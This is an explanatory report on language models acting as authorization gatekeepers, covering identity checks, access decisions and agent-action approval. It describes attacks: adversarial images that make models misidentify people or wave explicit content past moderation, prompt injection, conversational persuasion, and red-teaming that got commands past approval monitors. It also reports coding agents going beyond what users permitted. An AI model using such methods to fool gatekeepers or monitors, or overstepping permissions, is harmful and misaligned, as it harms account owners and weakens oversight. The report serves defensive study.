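# Language models as authorization gatekeepers: attacks and safeguards

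## What does it mean for a language model to decide who or what gets in?

A language model is a computer program that takes text as input and writes text in reply. A vision-language model also takes images. Both kinds of model now screen requests from customers who have lost a password, advertisers who want to publish a picture, and software that needs access to a database. A gatekeeper model is a language model whose output determines whether a person, item or request gets through. This includes a model whose recommendations a human reviewer always approves, even though the reviewer formally has the last word.

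### Identity, permission and enforcement

Computer security distinguishes between authentication, which establishes who someone is, authorization, which decides what they may do, and enforcement, which carries out that decision. At a hotel, the receptionist authenticates a guest by checking their passport, the booking determines which room the guest may enter, and the lock on the door enforces that decision.

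The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines authentication more narrowly in its digital identity *Glossary*. There it means proving possession and control of an "authenticator", such as a password or a cryptographic device, that the service has already tied to an account. A new customer has no authenticator yet, and a returning one may have lost it. The service then has to check the person's identity from evidence, usually a document and a face image. This is called identity proofing, or "know your customer" (KYC) at banks.

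NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) divide identity proofing into three steps. Resolution collects enough evidence and personal details to single out one real person. Validation confirms that the evidence is genuine and the details accurate. Verification confirms that the applicant is the person the document was issued to. A genuine but stolen passport, for example, passes validation but should fail verification. A forged passport with the applicant's own photo should fail validation, even though the face matches.

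None of this determines what the person is allowed to have, and the same guidelines exclude the question of whether someone is entitled to a benefit or service. Identity and entitlement are easy to conflate with a gatekeeper model, because one prompt can include both whether the selfie matches the driving licence and whether to unlock the account, and the model can output a single word for both.

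NIST's *Glossary* of access-control terms distinguishes the policy decision point, which computes access decisions by evaluating the applicable policies, from the policy enforcement point, which applies those decisions when a request for a protected resource arrives. Ideally, enforcement is done by a reference monitor, a component that every request must pass through and that no outsider can tamper with. NIST also names a policy information point, which only supplies facts to the decision point. A language model that reports "the faces match" to a program that checks further conditions is supplying information. If the model's "yes" is enough to grant access, the model is the decision point, even if the organisation officially assigns that role elsewhere. If the model can also call the function that resets the password, it does part of the enforcement too.

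### Three jobs for a gatekeeper model

Identity checks are the most familiar gatekeeping task. A person claims to be someone and submits evidence, and the model judges whether the claim is true. The person either is or isn't who they claim to be, even when that is hard to establish from a photo.

In content approval, the model checks an item, such as a post, image or advertisement, against written rules about what the organisation will publish. The right answer can depend on how a reviewer interprets the rules, so two careful reviewers may disagree even when neither has been deceived.

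In access grants, the requester's identity is usually already known. An employee requests a confidential file, or a program requests permission to run a command, and the model judges whether the request fits the policy and the circumstances. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), describes software agents that take actions such as deploying code with limited human supervision. A gatekeeper model may therefore be judging a request that another language model wrote.

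### How an image becomes a verdict

A typical vision-language model has three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model (*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The encoder turns the image into lists of numbers. The projector converts these into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image and text together.

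According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. The model then averages neighbouring patches to shrink the grid to 16 by 16, which leaves 256 "visual tokens". A token is the unit in which a language model handles its input (for text, a word or a fragment of one). Each visual token combines sixteen patches, a square of 56 by 56 pixels. If a driving licence fills the frame, the date of birth may occupy only a few of those squares.

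The visual tokens then join the text. In the notation of *LatentLens* (2026), slightly simplified, the language model receives a single sequence

(p₁, …, pₘ, e₁, …, eₙ),

where the p's are the projected pieces of the image and the e's are the pieces of text. The operator's instructions, the applicant's message and the applicant's photo all sit in that one sequence. Nothing in the format itself ranks the operator's instructions above a sentence that happens to appear in the photo. Developers mark which part came from whom and train the model to respect the marking, but this is a learned habit and not a wall between channels.

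The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that a vision-language model generates only text tokens, one after another. Each new token depends on the image, the prompt and the output so far. To get a decision, the operator asks for an answer in a fixed form, such as the word "approve" or a field marked true or false, and ordinary software reads that answer as yes or no. The software also needs a rule for replies that don't fit this form, such as one saying that the faces appear to match but glare hides part of the document.

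A conventional rule engine works differently from a language model. NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations* describes attribute-based access control, in which a program checks attributes of the subject, the object, the requested operation and sometimes the environment against a policy. A hospital's rule might let a nurse open a record if the patient is on the nurse's ward and the nurse is on shift. The same attributes always produce the same answer, and an auditor can read the rule that produced it. But the engine cannot look at a photograph, so it depends on another component for its facts. If one of those facts is false, the engine can grant access it should have denied, even though it applied the rule correctly.

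NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors* explains that face matching software turns each face image into a mathematical representation called a template, then compares two templates to produce a similarity score. The system declares a match if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. The matcher does not assess glare, expiry dates or the applicant's story. An impostor can fool it with a good enough likeness but cannot give it instructions, because it has no input for them.

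A gatekeeper model can do parts of both jobs, and it can also read the document and answer the customer's questions. This breadth makes it attractive, but it also means that the verdict depends on far more than how closely two faces match. An operator can ask the model for a confidence figure, but that figure is also generated text, and nothing guarantees that verdicts given with "95 per cent" confidence are right 95 times in a hundred.

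### Two kinds of error

A gatekeeper makes a false acceptance when it lets through someone or something it should stop, and a false rejection when it stops someone or something it should let through. For biometric systems, the ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) defines the false accept rate as the proportion of false claims that a system accepts, and the false reject rate as the proportion of true claims that it rejects. Because the two rates have different denominators, a single "accuracy" figure can be misleading.

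A gatekeeper that makes fewer errors overall can still admit far more impostors. Suppose a service receives 100,000 recovery requests, 99,000 from account owners and 1,000 from impostors, each with one attempt. NIST requires that face matchers used for identity proofing wrongly match at most 1 in 10,000 comparisons of different people, and wrongly fail at most 1 in 100 comparisons of the same person. A matcher exactly at those limits turns away 990 owners and admits, on average, one impostor in every ten such batches. A hypothetical gatekeeper model that rejects 0.5 per cent of owners and accepts 2 per cent of impostors turns away 495 owners and admits 20 impostors per batch. The model is right in 99.5 per cent of cases and the matcher in 99.0 per cent, but the model admits 200 times as many impostors.

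An operator can adjust a matcher's threshold to change the balance between its two kinds of error. A higher threshold admits fewer impostors but turns away more legitimate users. A language model that writes "yes" or "no" has no threshold to adjust. The operator can reword the prompt to demand more caution, but must then retest the model to find out how much each error rate has changed.

The ISO/IEC standard also excludes people who deliberately try to subvert the system, so its false accept rate in effect measures how often the system accepts impostors who present their own faces. NIST sets a separate limit for presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a fake such as a printed photo, a replayed video or a mask. Fewer than 7 per cent of these attacks may succeed in testing. If all 1,000 impostors in the example used fakes of the kinds tested, a system just inside that limit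 could admit nearly 70 of them.

### One recovery request, step by step

A deliberate attacker can exploit account recovery, which NIST describes as the process for a customer who has lost control of the authenticators needed to log in. The customer may present a recovery code, use a prearranged contact, or repeat part of the identity proofing. A customer who succeeds can add a new authenticator to the account, so whoever passes the check then controls the account.

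Imagine a service that uses a gatekeeper model for this. "Outsider" here means whoever is making the request, honest or not.

1. The outsider opens a support chat and names an account. Anyone can name any account, so this input is entirely in the outsider's hands.
2. The service asks for a photo of an identity document and a selfie. The outsider controls the document, the face, the lighting and the phone, including any software that sits between the camera and the upload. NIST's definition of remote proofing concedes as much: the provider controls neither the location nor the devices.
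3. The service's software assembles the model's input from its own instructions, the account record, the two images and the chat so far. The outsider supplied the images and half of the chat.
4. The model writes its verdict. The outsider cannot edit it, but has shaped much of what it rests on, and in a chat can read the reply and try another approach.
5. Ordinary software reads the verdict and, in a sound design, checks other conditions, such as the number of recent attempts. The outsider should control nothing here.
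6. The service sends a password-reset link. If the address comes from the account record, the outsider has no say in where the link goes. If the service accepts an address typed into the chat, the outsider chooses who receives the key.

NIST's recovery rules let a provider repeat only the verification step if it has kept a face image or a copy of the document from the original enrolment. The provider compares the claimant with what it already holds, so an impostor controls only one side of the comparison. When the model compares a selfie with a licence uploaded a minute earlier, the impostor controls both sides, and a match shows only that the two pictures agree. The rules also require the provider to send a message about every recovery to the addresses stored in the account, which gives the real owner a chance to object, though possibly after the reset has gone through.

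### Four routes to a wrong grant

An attacker can **change what the model perceives** by falsifying its evidence, without altering its task. Examples include forged documents, presentation attacks, and face morphs, which blend two people into one photo that both can match. Camera injection replaces the live camera signal with prepared video. An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly so that a model perceives something different from what a person sees. All of these attacks enter at the second step of the recovery request.

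**Giving the model instructions.** In prompt injection, the attacker submits text or other content as data and the model follows it as an instruction. The words might stand on the document itself. The model can read every detail of the evidence correctly and still return the wrong verdict, because it has taken part of the evidence for part of its orders. (NIST uses "injection attack" for feeding false media into an identity check, which is camera injection and unrelated to prompt injection.)

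**Persuading the model in conversation.** NIST defines social engineering as deceiving an individual into revealing information or giving unauthorized access by winning their confidence and trust. The definition was written for people, but attackers can tell the same stories about urgent travel or a broken phone to a model that chats with applicants. The attacker uses the channel meant for applicants and gives false reasons to approve the request. The line between this and prompt injection is blurred, since a chat message that falsely claims to come from the service's own staff could count as either.

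**Exploiting a missing check around the model.** An attacker can gain access even if the model makes no mistake, when the surrounding software fails to check a required condition at the fifth or sixth step of the recovery request. *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Meta explained a wave of Instagram takeovers this way, saying that its AI support tool worked as intended but a separate piece of code failed to compare the email address in the request with the one on file.

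## How well do models make access decisions when nobody is attacking them?

### Where models decide and where they only advise

In two customer support setups, a model talks to the customer but neither decides nor advises on whether the customer is who they claim to be. Salesforce (2025) offers developers a ready-made verification routine in which the model asks for a username or email address and a pre-built action emails the customer a code. In ServiceNow's *Email One-time passwords (OTP) authentication*, a guide to setting up voice agents, the caller gives the code to the model, but the platform checks it.

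In March, Meta (2026) began rolling out a support assistant worldwide that can reset passwords and change profile settings itself. In some cases in the US and Canada, it also helps people who cannot log in. The model therefore triggers the action that restores access, but Meta did not specify in its announcement which component decides whether the person owns the account. When it later explained the Instagram takeovers, Meta said the email check was in separate code.

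In customer onboarding, models mostly supply the facts used to make a decision. Grab, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing and payments company, built a small vision-language model to read identity documents because conventional text recognition struggled with the region's languages and formats. HKU SPACE's *Sun Finance automates ID extraction and fraud detection with generative AI* reports that the lender raised extraction accuracy from 79.7 to 90.8 per cent by combining text recognition with a language model. About one extraction in eleven was still wrong, and those errors carry into any decision based on them. At the payments company Stripe, AI agents research compliance cases and humans control the outcome, which HKU SPACE's *Production-grade AI agents for financial compliance* calls "human-centered validation".

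In content moderation, by contrast, the model makes the decision. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta plans to hand enforcement decisions to AI systems once they consistently outperform its existing methods, while people keep the final say on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta reports that in early tests one system caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes, but it doesn't publish the error rate of either the system or the teams.

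Models also decide whether software agents may act. A coding agent is a language model that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, and users previously approved its riskier commands one by one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a second model now makes these decisions on several of the company's plans. The user takes over again only after the second model has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which a separate agent approves or rejects any action that would leave the sandbox, the restricted area where the coding agent can work freely.

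Microsoft previewed a more cautious arrangement for access reviews, the periodic checks on whether employees should keep their permissions. A fixed scoring formula recommended approval or denial, a language model explained the recommendation, and a person decided. Microsoft withdrew the preview in March 2026 after customer feedback.

### Models against tired humans

One argument for letting a model approve an agent's actions is that people do it badly. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and swapped one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the model blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in the session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so the gap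 may be smaller in practice. But real users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, which suggests they may not read them closely.

Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a worse result. The model missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had permitted the action, which is an authorization error in the strict sense. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

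### Phone permissions and personal preferences

It is easier to agree about dangerous commands than about most access decisions. The most detailed study of these less clear decisions, *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain et al., 2025, ETH Zurich and Huawei), recruited 307 smartphone users in the US and UK. Each participant wrote a "privacy statement", a few sentences about what they were willing to share, and then decided whether particular smartphone apps should have access to things such as their camera, contacts and location. Together, the participants made 14,682 decisions on 111 different requests.

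Six language models judged the same requests without seeing the privacy statements. Each agreed with the majority of participants on 75 to 86 per cent of requests. The researchers had also fixed a right answer in advance for twelve requests. Six were essential, such as a camera app asking for the camera when the user wants to take a picture, and all six models allowed every one. The other six brought no apparent benefit or had nothing to do with what the user was doing. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all of these, but Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused only three. Groschupp and colleagues found that some models granted access when a justification merely sounded plausible, for instance that a booking app needs the user's location because booking is a location-based service.

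Agreement with the majority is a poor measure of safety. Most participants allowed two of the six requests that should have been refused. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six, so they agreed with the majority on only 67 per cent of them. Grok 3 wrongly allowed three, yet agreed with the majority on 83 per cent.

The models matched individual participants' decisions less often than the majority's. Without the participants' privacy statements, GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3 each agreed with about two thirds of individual decisions, and for one participant Mistral's agreement was as low as 27 per cent. Adding each person's statement to the prompt raised average agreement by only about four percentage points for GPT-4o and two and a half for Mistral, though agreement rose by 55 points for one participant and fell by 33 for another. The participants with the largest gains tended to have written strong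 statements and made decisions consistent with them, while some of those whose agreement fell had made decisions that contradicted their statements.

When a participant and the model disagree, the participant may be the one who is wrong. The researchers showed participants some of the personalized model's decisions with its reasons, including 611 where the two had disagreed. Participants preferred the model's choice in 49 per cent of these disagreements, kept their own in 42 per cent and were unsure about the rest. They switched to the model's choice more often when they had allowed something the model refused (60 per cent) than when they had refused something the model allowed (27 per cent). Participants had just read the model's reasons, so the study can't show whether the model was right or only persuasive.

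Personalization can make a model less safe. Participants refused only 55 per cent of the requests that the researchers thought everyone should refuse, so a model that faithfully copies its user's decisions will also allow many of these requests. Personalization did make both models more cautious overall. GPT-4o allowed something the participant had refused in 16.4 per cent of decisions without the participant's statement and 10.4 per cent with it. But on the requests that should have been refused, the same figure for Mistral doubled with the statement, from 4.4 to 8.8 per cent. One participant had written "I grant all permissions an app wants/needs", and a model that follows such a statement will allow requests it would otherwise have refused.

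One way to limit the damage is to let the model decide only when it is confident. The researchers measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to the word "allow" or "deny" as it wrote it, rather than by asking the model how sure it was. This lets the operator set a threshold for accepting each answer. When they accepted GPT-4o's "allow" only at 100 per cent and its "deny" at 50 per cent or more, the model decided 64 per cent of requests and never allowed anything the participant had refused. However, 30 per cent of the decisions it made were refusals of something the participant would have allowed. The researchers chose these thresholds on the same data they used to score them, so the model may wrongly allow some requests on other data. The method also doesn't carry over to every model. GPT-4.1's probabilities had no significant correlation with how far participants agreed among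 themselves, and GPT-5's probabilities aren't available at all.

In all of these results, apps could ask for more access than they needed, as real apps do, but the study excluded prompt injection and false claims planted in app descriptions. The models that accepted a flimsy reason for sharing location did so even though nobody had written it to fool them.

### Models trained to apply a written policy

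Phone permissions depend on the user's preferences, which is a good reason to use a language model that can interpret them from a written description. An organisation's access policy is usually already written as conditions, and two 2026 studies trained models to follow such conditions.

Zisad (2026), in *LLMAC*, used a homework submission and grading system with seven access rules. For example, only the author may replace a piece of homework, and only before submitting it. A program generated 10,000 requests and used the rules to work out the right answer to each. Zisad trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on a tenth of this data. The model reached 98.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 58.5 per cent for a version of attribute-based access control and 14.5 per cent for a version of role-based access control.

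The comparison is less impressive than it looks. The program that produced the correct answers is a rule engine, so a rule engine can get every request right. The attribute-based baseline scored zero on grading requests, which are allowed only after a piece of homework has at least two reviews. Any ordinary rule engine can check that, so the baseline must have lacked the condition.

The test may also have been very easy. The model made errors only on requests to replace homework, which it decided correctly 92.1 per cent of the time. The published scores are consistent with a test of 200 requests, of which only 29 should have been approved: 26 uploads, which the policy lets anyone make, and three replacements, all of which the model refused. If so, a program that allowed uploads and refused everything else would also have scored 98.5 per cent.

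Zisad also values the explanations the model gives with each decision. One published example reads "Homework already submitted or user not the author", which leaves the user to guess which reason applied. A program that checked the conditions one at a time could report which one failed.

*Chain-of-Authorization* takes on a harder problem, a model that holds information some of its users may not have. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, attach permission labels to users, documents and tools, and train the model to write out three steps before it answers. It names the labels the request requires, then the labels the user holds, and then decides whether they match. The rule is

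allow if and only if C_req ⊆ C_u,

where C_req is the set of labels the request requires and C_u the set the user holds. A user with the label "chemistry" who asks something that needs "biology" should get a refusal.

Across five datasets and three small models, the trained models refused nearly all unauthorized requests. Their written steps affect the answer, since refusals rose from 0 to 100 per cent when Li and colleagues inserted a false mismatch into the steps for requests that the model would normally have answered. The training reduced accuracy only slightly on phone commands, but on a broad knowledge test one model's accuracy for authorized users was ten points lower than with ordinary training. Even without adversarial wording, the smallest model failed to refuse 6.5 per cent of requests from users with no permissions, which ought to be the easiest case.

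Once the labels are known, a single line of code can check whether one set contains another, without the 6.5 per cent failure rate. For documents and tools, the labels exist before the request arrives, so ordinary software can withhold the document or block the tool without using the model. The model is useful when nobody has labelled the request. If a user asks a question whose answer the model learned in training, there is no document to withhold, and something has to judge whether the question is about biology. A language model can judge the topic, and code can still check the permission afterwards.

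### Average error and worst-case error

A gatekeeper that is 98.5 per cent accurate makes 15,000 mistakes in a million requests. If the mistakes affect ordinary users, the operator can plan for them with appeals and a support desk. The same reasoning does not apply to an attacker, who chooses what to submit.

A test on ordinary traffic measures the average error

E = Σ p(x) · e(x),

where p(x) is the share of traffic that request x makes up and e(x) is the chance that the model gets it wrong. For security, what matters is the largest e(x) among the requests that the model should refuse. This can be 100 per cent even when the average is tiny. Suppose the model always wrongly grants one kind of request that makes up one in 100,000 of ordinary traffic. That adds 0.001 of a percentage point to the average error, and a test of 10,000 typical requests has about a 90 per cent chance of containing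 no example of it. An attacker who finds it can get in every time.

The mistakes in these studies cluster, which makes a limit on attempts less useful than it would be if they were random. The homework model's errors all fell on one action, and the phone models that failed did so on requests with a plausible excuse. If errors were random, with a 1.5 per cent chance of a wrongful grant on each try, an attacker would need 46 tries for an even chance of getting in, and few services would allow that many. But an attacker who learns where the errors cluster can target those requests, and a limit on attempts per account does little against someone who has already learned this elsewhere.

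Developers' headline numbers can mislead when they measure only how often a model approves requests. OpenAI's reviewer approves 99.1 per cent of real requests to leave the sandbox, which Trębacz and colleagues rightly present as a measure of usability, but a reviewer that approved everything would score 100 per cent. The same reviewer stopped 90.3 per cent of artificial cases in which an agent oversteps its instructions, and testers who tried to mislead it found ways to get commands approved.

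Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research search for failures in Anthropic's approval model. Apollo's synthetic attacks got past the model 12 per cent of the time at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns against treating the 7 per cent as the miss rate on real traffic, and a miss rate from real traffic would not show how often an attacker would succeed either. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened model caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the original had caught.

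## How can an altered image make the model see something else?

An attacker who wants a gatekeeper model to wrongly grant a request can look for one it already misjudges, or make one by altering an image in ways a person would hardly notice. For over a decade, researchers studied such adversarial images mainly as a curiosity, such as a photo of a panda that a program labelled a gibbon, but these mistakes matter more when the label can give someone access to an account.

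### Images as points in a space of meanings

A vision encoder turns each image into numbers that work like the coordinates of a point, and training places images with similar content close together. Many encoders put written descriptions in the same space, so a photo of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog". The language model receives the coordinates instead of the photo, so if they are the coordinates of a cat, it will describe a cat.

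Write f(x) for the point where the encoder places image x. An adversarial image x′ meets two conditions at once:

x′ differs little from x, but f(x′) lies far from f(x).

Making the model see a particular subject is harder than just making it wrong, because the attacker has to bring f(x′) close to that subject's point instead of moving it anywhere far enough from the original image's point.

A small change can move the point a long way because an image contains so many values. A picture of 896 by 896 pixels has about 2.4 million, counting red, green and blue separately. Random noise raises some values and lowers others, so most of the effects cancel out, but an attacker chooses the direction of each change so that the effects add up. If an encoder simply summed its inputs, these changes would move the result about 1,550 times (the square root of 2.4 million) as far as random noise of the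 same strength. Real encoders are more complicated, but they also respond to many tiny changes whose effects add up.

To calculate those directions, an attacker needs to inspect an encoder's inner workings, which companies keep private for their commercial models. But an image altered to fool public encoders often fools private ones too, an effect researchers call transfer. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* that developers often build multimodal models on encoders they have already trained for other purposes, and the new models inherit those encoders' weaknesses.

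In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) suggest another reason: the alterations contain real traces of the subject they imitate. When they altered random noise, instead of a photo, to match a written description of a celebrity, the result contained a rough figure of that person and legible fragments of the words. Encoders trained separately by different companies could all pick up such traces.

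Transfer attacks work well against recent models. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, altered 1,000 photographs so that models would describe a different, chosen picture. They counted an attack as successful if another language model judged that the description shared the chosen picture's main subject, even if other details differed. In August 2026 they tested five commercial models. The attack succeeded on 55.7 per cent of images with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 75.6 per cent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 81.2 per cent with Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

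Better models are not reliably harder to fool. Claude Opus 5 resisted somewhat better than Claude Opus 4.8, which the same attack fooled 82.2 per cent of the time, but Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash. Attacks also improved faster than the models did. On average, the strongest earlier method fooled the five newest models 45 per cent of the time, and the new one fooled them 67 per cent of the time.

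### Ninety altered photographs of famous people

Zhang and colleagues, whose study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, used basic techniques about ten years old to measure the least that an attacker could achieve. For their identity test, they took photos of ten public figures, including Taylor Swift and Jackie Chan, and altered each photo nine times, once to imitate each of the other nine people. They then asked four commercial models who was in each of the 90 images.

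| Model | Named the chosen wrong person | Failed to name the true person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |

The first column applies to a gatekeeper that protects existing accounts, since an impostor has to make the model identify them as the account's owner. A banned customer who wants to open a new account only has to avoid being recognised, which the second column shows is much easier.

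The test excluded Claude and GPT models because they refuse to identify people in images. That rule restricts what they may say but doesn't make their perception more reliable. In a separate test with a news article about an actor's death, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not refuse, and both named Elon Musk in every attempt, even though the article's text named the actor.

Fainter alterations almost never produced the chosen identity, and the alterations that worked were sometimes visible, especially in high-resolution images. An attacker has less reason to hide the alteration in a fully automated check, because no person looks at the picture. But Zhang and colleagues submitted image files. If a service requires a live selfie, the attacker must also get a prepared image past the camera.

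### When others believe a model, and when they take its acceptance as approval

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority that an attacker can exploit in a model. One is epistemic authority, which a model has when people believe what it says. They altered photos of eight well-documented historical events, including the moon landing, and asked six models whether the pictures were authentic. The share of trials in which a model called the event fake ranged from 37.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview. A user who trusts the model may then believe that the event never happened.

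A model has compliance authority when others treat its willingness to process something as a sign that the content is allowed. In one experiment, researchers took ten sexually explicit photos. Two commercial detectors had flagged every photo, with average confidence above 98 per cent, and three image-generating models had refused to make cartoon versions of any of them. The researchers then made 100 altered versions of the photos, designed so that the models would perceive harmless objects. Neither detector flagged any of the altered images, and both labelled them "neutral" with average confidence above 90 per cent. The three image-generating models accepted between 70 and 100 per cent of the requests, depending on the model and the kind of object, and the resulting cartoons still showed the explicit content.

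These rates measure how often a model agreed to redraw a picture, which is not quite the same as approving it for publication. When asked, ChatGPT also said the altered images were suitable to post on social media, but the researchers give no success rate for that question. The result for the two detectors is more direct evidence about moderation, because a platform would use them to decide what to let through. It also shows that the problem isn't confined to language models.

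Two similar tests targeted narrower rules. One image generator refused every request to depict real public figures in a new scene, but accepted 86 per cent of the same requests when the photos were altered. Another had a rule against removing clothing from pictures of women, but accepted 81 per cent of such requests when the pictures were altered. In most of the results that the researchers checked by hand, the generated picture still showed the original person. They suspect that the system uses the encoder's coordinates to decide whether to allow a request, but preserves what is visible in the altered picture when it draws the new one.

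A gatekeeper model can have the authority both to assert facts and to accept requests. The surrounding software treats its output "the faces match" as true, and every later step treats its output "approve" as permission. An altered image can make both outputs wrong, and later steps won't detect the error unless one of them examines the image again.

### Why training a model to behave well does not help

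Developers train language models to be honest, follow their operator's rules and refuse harmful requests. This training, usually called alignment, is meant to stop a model from doing something wrong when it interprets its input correctly, but an altered image can make it misinterpret that input. If the model identifies an explicit photo as a toy, "this is fine to post" is an honest answer that follows the rules. A more obedient model would make the same mistake, because the rules allow pictures of toys.

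An adversarial image changes what the model sees, unlike prompt injection, in which the submitted content contains instructions for the model. An operator therefore can't fix the problem by adding a stricter policy to the prompt. A rule such as "reject any applicant whose face does not match the document" only works if the model perceives the faces correctly.

*Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NeurIPS conference, found that barely visible changes to an image can also control each token a model writes. An attacker could therefore choose the verdict of a gatekeeper that answers with a single word.

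However, word-by-word control may not transfer to private models as well as misrecognition does. Zhang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which images that made models misrecognise a subject transferred consistently, but images designed to make models break their rules or follow hidden instructions did not. Word-by-word control is therefore probably a greater risk to operators who run publicly available models than to those who use private ones, though private models remain exposed to misrecognition.

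Researchers have concentrated on images. Of the 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses that Jain and colleagues catalogued in detail, 58 involved images or video. They sorted attacks by the attacker's goal, such as wrong answers, forbidden content or control over the model's behaviour. An attacker who wants the model to wrongly grant authorization could use a method from any of these groups.

### Text is harder to alter than faces

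Alterations worked less well on images with prominent text in Zhang and colleagues' tests. In one test, they tried to make models name Elon Musk as the subject of a news article about a drug arrest. When they altered only the photo in the article, the attack failed on every model, probably because the models could read the text. Altering the entire screenshot made Grok and Qwen name Musk every time, but both still gave the right name when asked what the article said. Photos of medicine packages needed a much stronger alteration, which made five of six models describe a drug that causes birth defects as safe to take during pregnancy.

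Research on document-reading models has found similar evidence. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked a model using only the text it returned, as an outsider would. They could make it repeat itself or stop early on some demonstration pages, but in a small pilot they never got it to output text of their choice. In a separate test of general disruption, none of the nine pages they completed reached their threshold for success.

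An attacker who knows everything about the model can do much better. Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfeit Answers*, altered 1,000 invoices and asked two small document-reading models questions about them. They forced one chosen false answer almost 100 per cent of the time on one model and just under 80 per cent on the other, while most other answers about the same invoice did not change. Forcing several answers at once was harder, and on the second model success fell almost to zero with two.

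An impostor who wants a licence to pass as someone else's may need to change the name, date of birth and document number together and make them agree with the account record, but someone who is too young for a service needs only one false date. An operator can make the attack harder by asking about several fields and comparing each answer with records the applicant didn't supply.

In the news test, the models could ignore an altered photo because the text contained the answer. But the text on a driving licence can't establish whether a selfie shows the holder, so the model has to compare the selfie with the portrait.

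Even without an attacker, a model that reads clean documents well may read poor photos badly. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) compared 18 systems on degraded images of text and found that those with higher accuracy on clean images were not always more robust. Performance dropped considerably more on charts and tables than on ordinary document pages.

### Naming a celebrity and matching a selfie

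In the identity test with public figures, the model had to name the person in a photo, which it can do only if it learned that person's face in training. In a recovery check, it usually has to decide whether two photos show the same person, and it has probably never seen either photo. An operator therefore can't use the 22 to 54 per cent success rates to estimate how often an impostor with an altered selfie would pass.

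Zhang and colleagues did one small test that comes closer. They showed Claude Opus 4.6 a computer-generated photo of a woman next to an altered version of the same photo. Claude identified the pictures as two different people of different genders, and Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT made the same mistake. This error is a false rejection. An impostor needs the model to mistake two different people for the same person, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test here.

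When the researchers then asked which of the two images was manipulated, all three models identified it by its visible noise. So the models could detect the alteration but didn't take it into account when comparing the faces. An operator could ask about manipulation separately. But choosing the altered image from a pair is easier than judging a single selfie, and the researchers had made little effort to hide their alterations.

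Many models are also poor at matching faces in unaltered photos. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, gave open models thousands of pairs of photos and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Half of the pairs did, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The best open model averaged 81.1 per cent across six datasets, compared with 97.3 per cent for a dedicated face recogniser. On photos taken up to 30 years apart, which is relevant to old documents, the open model scored 66.0 per cent and the dedicated recogniser 98.3 per cent. On another dataset, the open model's accuracy ranged from 60.4 per cent for African faces to 76.7 per cent for Caucasian faces. The datasets' licences prevented the researchers from testing commercial models, which may do better.

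A language model can also give a similarity score instead of a yes or no, but the scores may be too coarse to set a strict threshold. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), only four models gave scores fine enough to reach a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, and NIST's limit for identity proofing is ten times stricter. The weaker general-purpose models had equal error rates of 16 to 34 per cent, measured at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. An impostor may not need an adversarial image to fool such a model, because an ordinary photo of someone who looks similar might be enough.

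### How well do defences work?

*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides defences into three groups. Developers can train the model in advance to withstand altered images, adjust it while it is in use, or leave it unchanged and clean up the images it receives.

The most widely trusted defense is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on altered images labeled with the right answers. According to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), it is popular because it holds up comparatively well against attackers who adapt to it, but training a vision-language model this way from scratch takes a lot of computing power.

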